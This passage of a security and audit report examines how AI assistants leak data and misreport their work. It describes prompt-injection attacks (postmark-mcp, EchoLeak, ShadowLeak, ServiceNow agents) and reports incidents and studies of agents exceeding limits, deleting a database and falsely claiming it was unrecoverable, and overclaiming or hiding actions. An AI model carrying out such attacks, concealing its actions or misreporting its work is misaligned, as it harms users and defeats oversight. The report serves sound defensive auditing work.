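Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows how little a customer could have seen. The sending function added the hidden recipient after it had received the model's request. It then logged the visible recipient and the subject, and returned a message to the model saying that the email had gone to that recipient. The harness and any gateway in front of the tool would therefore have recorded an ordinary request and an ordinary success. Network monitoring would have shown a connection to Postmark, as expected.

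The extra recipient should have appeared in Postmark's delivery log. The tool sent messages straight to Postmark, so a customer's own mail server might have had no record of them. To match recipients, a company would have had to download Postmark's log, and the matching would then have flagged the first copied message.

In the code that Snyk reproduced, only the ordinary sending function has the extra line, not the one that sends messages from a template, although Koi wrote that the package copied "every email".

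#### How long the copying lasted

According to Snyk's timeline, the first version of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September and the last on 17 September, so all the harmless versions came out within about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* both date version 1.0.16 to 17 September. These dates don't fit the impression Koi's report gives of a trusted tool that turned malicious after a long time. The report mentions 15 good versions, and its general warnings describe tools that work properly "for months".

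Snyk's opening sentence dates the change to 25 September, which contradicts its own timeline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi published its report that day, and by then the package was gone from npm. The malicious version was therefore available for about eight days. Deleting it from npm didn't remove it from customers' computers, so the copying could continue for as long as a company kept using it. None of these accounts includes the date when the last installed copy stopped running.

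#### The estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Many reports repeated a figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Nobody counted them. Koi called the figure a guess and showed how it got there:

1,500 weekly downloads × 20% in use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi gave no data to support the 20% or the 10 to 50 emails. It also counted each download in use as a separate organisation, although one developer may download several versions and automated systems download packages too. The email company Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, so the "weekly" figure was close to the total for the package's whole life. Infosecurity Magazine applies the 20% to 15,000 users, which would give 3,000 organisations, but still reports 300.

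The real number could be far below 3,000, because the evidence shows that the code copied messages and that people downloaded it, but not how many companies sent real mail with it.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data without a mail tool. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential data. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

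Microsoft's software blocked images from unknown sites, so the request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which then contacted the attacker. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

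A customer who had wanted to look for such an attack would have had several partial records:

| Record | What it could have shown | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server's log | The arrival of the outsider's email | No outgoing message to find |
| Copilot's list of accessed items | The outsider's email next to internal documents | Many harmless answers use both |
| Stored text of the answer | An image address with data in it | Someone has to search for it |
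| Web traffic log | A request to a Microsoft service | The attacker's address and the data are visible only in the full, decrypted request |

The stored answer would be the first place to look, because it contained both the address and the data. Copilot's prompt-injection flag would probably not have helped, because the email got past Microsoft's detector. The list of accessed items may also be incomplete for that period, because Microsoft did not fix the problem of missing entries until August 2025.

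A program can check each web address in the assistant's answer before the employee's software loads it. The program should decode the address, look for a second address inside it, and compare the rest with the text the model read. Approving an address because it belongs to a trusted company isn't enough if that company's server will fetch any page on request.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing requests. Their table of possible defences suggests that strict limits on where images may load from would have stopped the leak, but scanning outgoing traffic for personal data and web addresses would not have. They based the table on reasoning and ran no experiments.

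### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the employee's device made the first request, but *ShadowLeak*, an attack the security company Radware demonstrated later in 2025, did not use the customer's network at all. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that can spend half an hour reading websites and connected mailboxes to write a report. Radware sent a mailbox an email with hidden instructions. When the mailbox's owner asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took personal details from another message and opened a web address containing those details.

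The agent's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request went straight from there to Radware's test server. A company's web filter, laptop monitoring and mail log would all have missed it. The agent encoded the details before sending them, and Radware thinks this is why a later check let them through. Radware reports that its final version worked every time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

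A customer can detect this kind of leak only from the provider's records, which must include the full web address the agent opened, not just an entry such as "browser used". A company can add this route to its coverage test by asking the agent to open an address on a web server the company controls, then looking for that full address in the provider's export.

Radware, which was developing a product for protecting agents, recommends continuously comparing an agent's actions with the user's original request. If a user asked for a report on the day's emails and the agent opened a web page following instructions in one of them, that action would at least warrant review.

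### Agents that pass data to each other

Data can also reach the wrong person without leaving the company's systems. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, called tickets, and its Now Assist agents can recruit each other to help with a task. The security company AppOmni tested what this allows, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the results in November.

The tester created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's. This user wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the description from a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if necessary. An administrator then used a harmless agent that sorts tickets. That agent couldn't edit records, so it recruited one that could. The second agent copied the restricted text into the first user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt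 injection was on throughout.

The agents worked with the administrator's permissions, so every step was authorized. They used no email or outside address that could be flagged. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to email data out and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

A rule that flags only outside recipients would have missed the copied ticket. A better rule flags a copy when someone who can read the destination couldn't read the source. In AppOmni's test, that person was the user who planted the instruction. The same rule covers an email to an outsider, because the outsider couldn't read the original file. It will also flag a document that a manager deliberately shares with a new team.

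To apply the rule, an auditor has to link both agents' records, as with any delegated task. If the first agent reads a confidential file and sends the second one a summary, the summary has to keep the file's label, or the second agent's session will look harmless.

AppOmni suggests comparing the task an agent received with the tools it and its helpers used. For example, an agent asked to sort a ticket shouldn't need to read one ticket and edit another. AppOmni sells monitoring software that makes this comparison but doesn't report how often it raises false alarms. AppOmni also advises requiring approval for tools that edit records or send mail, and putting agents in separate teams so that a harmless one can't recruit a powerful one.

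### How long detection took in two incidents of 2026

Two incidents from 2026 have detailed timelines, though neither involved an ordinary office assistant. One was a security test with open internet access and some safeguards switched off, and the other involved an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards public models usually have.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a simulated hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

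That hour measures only the response, since the unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI acknowledged that general network monitoring had caught the agent, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor, so traffic to an ordinary website might not have raised one. By 1 October AISI had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

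The Australian incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released to parliament. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time, though other accounts say 18 June. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of earlier runs and had documented the access by 12 August. The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, but the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

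| Interval | AISI's test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start until the agent's operator noticed | About 3 days | Up to 54 days |
| From then until containment | Within 1 hour | At least 34 days, until the agency took the portal offline |
| From then until the operator told those affected | Not stated; GitHub heard before publication in August | At least 29 days |

The comparison is rough, because AISI could stop its own agents at once, but the Medicare agent had finished long before anyone reviewed its work. Taking the portal offline closed the weakness but couldn't undo the access. The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it accessed patient records.

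AISI was monitoring the traffic leaving its own systems, so it had an alert to act on. In the Australian timeline, the agency's first sign of the access was OpenAI's email. A company whose data passes through a provider's agent could also first learn of an incident from the provider, so their contract should specify how soon the provider must report an incident and to which address.

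## Comparing what employees believe with what the record shows

The forwarding checks raised the same flags when the employee sent a drawing to a new supplier and when an attacker got the price agreement. She knew the drawing had been sent but didn't know the attacker had the price agreement. The logs don't record what she knew, so an auditor has to ask her.

### Three accounts of one session

The comparison uses three accounts of the same session. The belief is what the employee thinks the assistant read, sent and changed. The report is what the assistant told the employee, mainly in its final answer. The log consists of the read record and the action record, checked where possible against a second source such as the mail server.

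| Belief and report | Report and log | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | None in communication, though the action may still have broken a rule |
| Differ | Agree | The interface buried the information, or she didn't read it |
| Agree | Differ | The assistant misreported, and she relied on what it told her |
| Differ | Differ | The assistant misreported, and she either found out some other way or has a separate wrong belief |

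"Misreported" here covers both false statements and omissions. It implies nothing about intent.

L is the set of logged events that matter, R is the set of events in the assistant's report, and B is the set of events the employee believes happened. X \ Y is the set of events in X but not in Y.

Omitted from the report: L \ R

False claims in the report: R \ L

Unknown to the employee: L \ B

False beliefs: B \ L

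The company has to decide beforehand which events matter, because a useful summary can't list all 40 files an assistant opened. It could reasonably choose every message sent, every record or setting changed, and every confidential file read.

A mismatch can also come from a faulty log. While Microsoft's Copilot log was omitting file names in 2025, an accurate statement that Copilot had used a certain file could have looked false. An auditor should therefore check the log's coverage test results before concluding that an assistant misreported.

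No published study appears to have compared office employees' beliefs about their AI assistants' actions with the assistants' logs. Most of the evidence below concerns programmers, whose sessions are easier for researchers to obtain. Programmers probably understand their agents better than most office staff do, but their agents also do longer and more complicated work, so it is hard to say whether the gap between belief and record would be larger or smaller in an ordinary office.

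### Steps that summaries leave out

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs that required reading a set of files. One job, turning a software team's list of pending tasks into a planning brief, was close to office work. The researchers compared each final report with the record of tool calls, and counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the model.

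Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those 774 runs (52.8%), the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 213 (27.5%), it didn't mention the gap, although it had been asked to explain how it had scoped the review. It disclosed the gap in only the remaining 152 (19.6%).

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Requiring agents to hand parts of the job to helper agents got more files read. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

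Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose, and found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the problem. Their rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a thread of 12 emails.

Agents can also leave their own actions out of what they tell users. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When these agents carried out a harmful action, they kept it from the user far more often than they disclosed it.

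An attacker can also dictate what the assistant tells the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker planted an instruction for a shopping assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user it had posted the five-star review she requested. The hidden text in message 9 of the supplier thread could likewise have included an instruction not to mention the outgoing email.

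### Background work and errors that people miss

An employee who doesn't watch an assistant work has to rely on its report. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did something else and came back only to inspect the result. Others said they skimmed summaries and approved commands without examining them. Some did this deliberately for unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

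The same researchers then ran a laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71, so most failures happened despite some checking. Often the check, such as rerunning the supplied example, was too general to reveal the defect. In five tasks, a participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

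Participants left the defect in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor would therefore learn little from an employee who is sure that the assistant did only what they asked.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some working developers take a similar shortcut by treating test results as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct.

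Defective code differs from an unwanted email, and little evidence concerns privacy directly. In a user study in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants watched agents carry out tasks that included six types of privacy and security attack. Their willingness to delegate such tasks didn't change significantly for any of the six. The study suggests that participants may not have been fully aware of the attacks, but they could also have noticed and not minded, so the result is only indirect evidence about what people notice.

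### Approvals given by habit

Many harnesses ask for permission before a risky tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed an earlier Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

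A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. If only 1% deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. A better test uses requests known to be dangerous. Hyrax reported on its blog that in such a test by Anthropic, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

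Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The test also used computer commands, which are harder to read than a message showing a recipient and a file name. Still, the decline over a session should concern any company that plans to have employees confirm outgoing emails. Employees may pay proper attention to 30 clear questions a month but probably won't if they get 50 in an afternoon.

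Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully. That may be right, but people can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

An auditor who finds "approved" in the action record should ask the employee what she thought she was approving.

### False claims of completion

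Several studies have compared agents' reports with what happened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, come closest to an audit of ordinary use. They randomly sampled 500 real programming sessions and took one work report from each where possible. After they removed reports that were out of scope or impossible to resolve, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

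An agent can do real work and still make a false claim about it. In a separate set of cases, users had challenged an agent's claim and the agent had conceded. In one, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy service was still running the older version. In another, the agent had merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. An office assistant could make the same kind of mistake by saving a reply as a draft and reporting that it had answered the customer.

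In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations, where a database shows whether a refund or booking change took place. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in 45% to 48% of cases. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the share was 3%. This suggests that independent checking helps, but only one domain allowed it and that domain had just 15 false claims, so other differences between the domains could explain the result.

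Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of episodes fell. This method misses every false report that the developer believed.

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other.

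| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% | All 435 sampled reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | An undisclosed gap or a false claim of full review | 54.6% | All 1,140 runs |
| Advani | A claim of success that the database contradicts | 6.2% | All 9,876 customer-service runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting that a developer objected to | 22.6% | 16,118 episodes of correction or objection |

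Advani's 6.2% is low mainly because the agents completed most of the tasks. A company that wants one figure for its own assistant should use all sampled sessions as the denominator, as Yang and colleagues did with reports, and give the share among failed sessions separately.

#### The deleted Replit database

A well-known false report came from the AI agent of Replit, a service for building software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was posting daily about a project he was building with the agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database and then told him the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post and called it unacceptable.

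These are first-hand accounts from the customer and the supplier, though neither is a complete log of the session. The agent correctly admitted that it had deleted the data, but its statement about recovery was false. An auditor therefore shouldn't trust an agent's admission of error more than its claim of success. The model generates both in the same way, so the auditor needs to check both against the system itself.

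### Wrong ideas about what an assistant can reach

Employees may also be wrong about what an assistant can access. Someone who asks about one folder may not realise that the assistant can search the whole document store with her permissions. No published study appears to have asked employees which files their assistant can open and compared the answers with its actual permissions. A company can make this comparison with little effort by asking 20 employees which of ten named files the assistant could read.

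An instruction to an AI assistant can expose more than the person giving it may expect. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case, made public by the security company NordLayer in November 2026, in which a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

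The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when it found a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. In one session it told the user that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

NordLayer found the case with its own monitoring product, and TechRadar's article cites no independent confirmation and includes no account from the engineer. A NordLayer expert said that engineers frequently tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, but this doesn't show what this engineer knew. The engineer may have known about the token but not the other passwords, or known what was in the file without realising that reading it would send everything to the AI service. Interviewing the engineer before showing them the log could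 have distinguished these possibilities.

In NordLayer's second case, an employee couldn't reach internal documents through the assistant's official connection. The employee asked whether creating a separate access token would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee's belief, the report and the log may all have agreed, even though the employee had bypassed a company restriction.

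### How to run the comparison

The interview has to come before the employee sees the log, because afterwards nobody can separate what she believed from what she has just learned. A practical procedure is:

1. Choose some sessions at random and others because they carried more risk, such as those in which the assistant sent something outside the company. Take only one session per employee.
2. Interview the employee within a day or two. Show her only her original request and the time, and ask what the assistant did.
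3. Ask everyone the same follow-up questions: which files it opened, whether it sent or changed anything, and what she approved. If only some people hear the question about sending, the question itself gives away the answer.
4. Show her the assistant's final answer and ask whether it changes her account. Record this separately.
5. List the events that matter from the log, then code each as reported, omitted, known, unknown or falsely believed.
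6. Show her the log and let her correct the auditor, who may have misread an ordinary business action.

Two people should code at least some of the sessions independently. Yang and colleagues did this for their types of false claim, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa for the company's coding would mean that its categories need clearer definitions. Cases that the log can't settle should get their own code, because otherwise coders will have to guess.

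Software can do part of the comparison between report and log. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alerts were correct. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alerts were correct. The older models Advani tested did much worse, with no AUROC above 0.65, because they tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A company should therefore test any such checker on sessions that people have already coded. The checker also can't replace the interview, since neither the report nor the log records what the employee believes.

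### The supplier email, coded

In the invented supplier-email example, the auditor interviews the employee the next morning. The employee says the assistant read the thread, probably opened the attachments and wrote a summary. When the auditor asks whether it sent anything, she says no. The summary cited the delivery schedule but not the price agreement.

| Event in the log | In the report | In her account | Code |
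|---|---|---|---|
| Read 12 messages | Yes | Yes | All agree |
| Read the delivery schedule | Yes | Probably | All agree |
| Read part of the confidential price agreement | No | Probably | Omitted from the report; she was partly aware |
| Sent the price agreement to an outside address | No | "It sent nothing" | Omitted from the report; false belief |

For the last event, her belief matches the assistant's report, but both differ from the log. The problem therefore lies in what the assistant told her. Reminding her to read reports more carefully would not have helped, because this one did not disclose the email.

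Two weeks later, the assistant sends the drawing to the new supplier, and all three accounts agree. She says she asked the assistant to send it, the assistant reports sending it, and the log contains her request and the address she typed.

### An invented sample of 100 sessions

Suppose a company's assistants ran 10,000 sessions last week, and in 500 of them an assistant sent something outside the company. The auditor randomly selects 50 of those higher-risk sessions and 50 of the other 9,500. The interviews and logs give these results:

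| Result | Higher-risk sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All three accounts agree | 29 | 44 |
| Report correct, employee unaware or mistaken | 5 | 1 |
| Report wrong or incomplete, employee unaware or mistaken | 7 | 2 |
| Report wrong or incomplete, employee knew anyway | 6 | 2 |
| Log can't settle it | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The employee was unaware or mistaken in 12 of the higher-risk sessions (24%) and 3 of the others (6%). Adding these together and reporting 15% would be wrong, because higher-risk sessions make up half of the sample but only 5% of the company's work. The company-wide estimate has to weight each group by its real share:

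0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.9%

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts, gives a 95% range for each group:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of sessions and z is 1.96. The range is 14% to 37% for higher-risk sessions and 2% to 16% for the others.

To get the company-wide margin of error, the auditor multiplies each group's margin by the group's weight, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the two results. This gives a range of about 3% to 17%. The auditor can say that employees misunderstood a minority of sessions, but not whether the number was closer to 300 or 1,700 that week. Narrowing the range for the ordinary sessions to about three points either way would require sampling roughly 240 of them.

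In 7 of the 12 higher-risk sessions where the employee was unaware or mistaken, the assistant's report was wrong or incomplete, which suggests that the company should fix those reports first. In the other 5, the report was correct, so the problem may have been the screen or the employee's attention.

This audit measures employees' understanding and would rarely catch an attack. If 1 session in 10,000 is attacked, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacked session. The supplier-email session would be more likely to be picked because it is one of the 500 that sent something outside, but its chance would still be only 10%.

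### Memory, blame and consent

An employee who forgets an email after three weeks looks the same in the table as one who never knew about it. Interviewing employees soon afterward reduces this problem. "I don't remember" should also have its own code, because not remembering whether the assistant opened an attachment is different from being certain it didn't.

People may also change their accounts to protect themselves. An employee who approved a bad email without reading it may claim that she checked it. One who deliberately leaked a file may say that the assistant acted on its own. Investigators can check part of this last claim against the log, which contains her request and shows where the recipient's address came from. Her statement is weaker evidence in a leak investigation than in a routine survey, where she has less reason to distort it.

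The company should therefore keep the survey separate from performance reviews and discipline, and give managers only the combined results. It can't promise complete confidentiality, though, because an interview may uncover a real leak. Before employees agree to take part, they need to know which findings the auditor must pass on.

Employees are also less free to refuse than they appear when their employer is the one asking, so refusing should have no consequences for them. Legal limits on monitoring staff apply even if employees agree. Refusals make the results less certain. If 8 of the 50 employees in the ordinary group had declined and 3 of the remaining 42 had been unaware, the number unaware among all 50 could be anywhere from 3 to 11, or 6% to 22%.

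### Whether a plain list would help

The harness could show the employee a short list of what it recorded, next to the assistant's answer. In the supplier-email example it might read:

- Read: 12 messages and 2 attachments, 1 of them confidential
- Sent: the price agreement, to 1 address outside the company

The harness should produce this list from its own records, because a list written by the model could have the same omissions as the summary. The list should give only counts for routine reads but name anything sent, changed or confidential. Otherwise, the one line that matters would be hard to find in a session with 40 files. The list would appear too late to stop the email at 10:03, but the employee could report the email a minute later.

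No study appears to have directly tested whether such a list corrects employees' beliefs. The results of the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues are mixed. Participants readily identified faulty code when a failed check pointed it out. They also caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it is consistent with attention fading once things seem to be working. Employees who see a harmless list every day may soon stop reading it.

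A company could find out by showing the list to a randomly chosen half of its employees for a month and then interviewing both halves about their higher-risk sessions. If the list cut the share of unaware or mistaken employees from 24% to 12%, about 160 interviews in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
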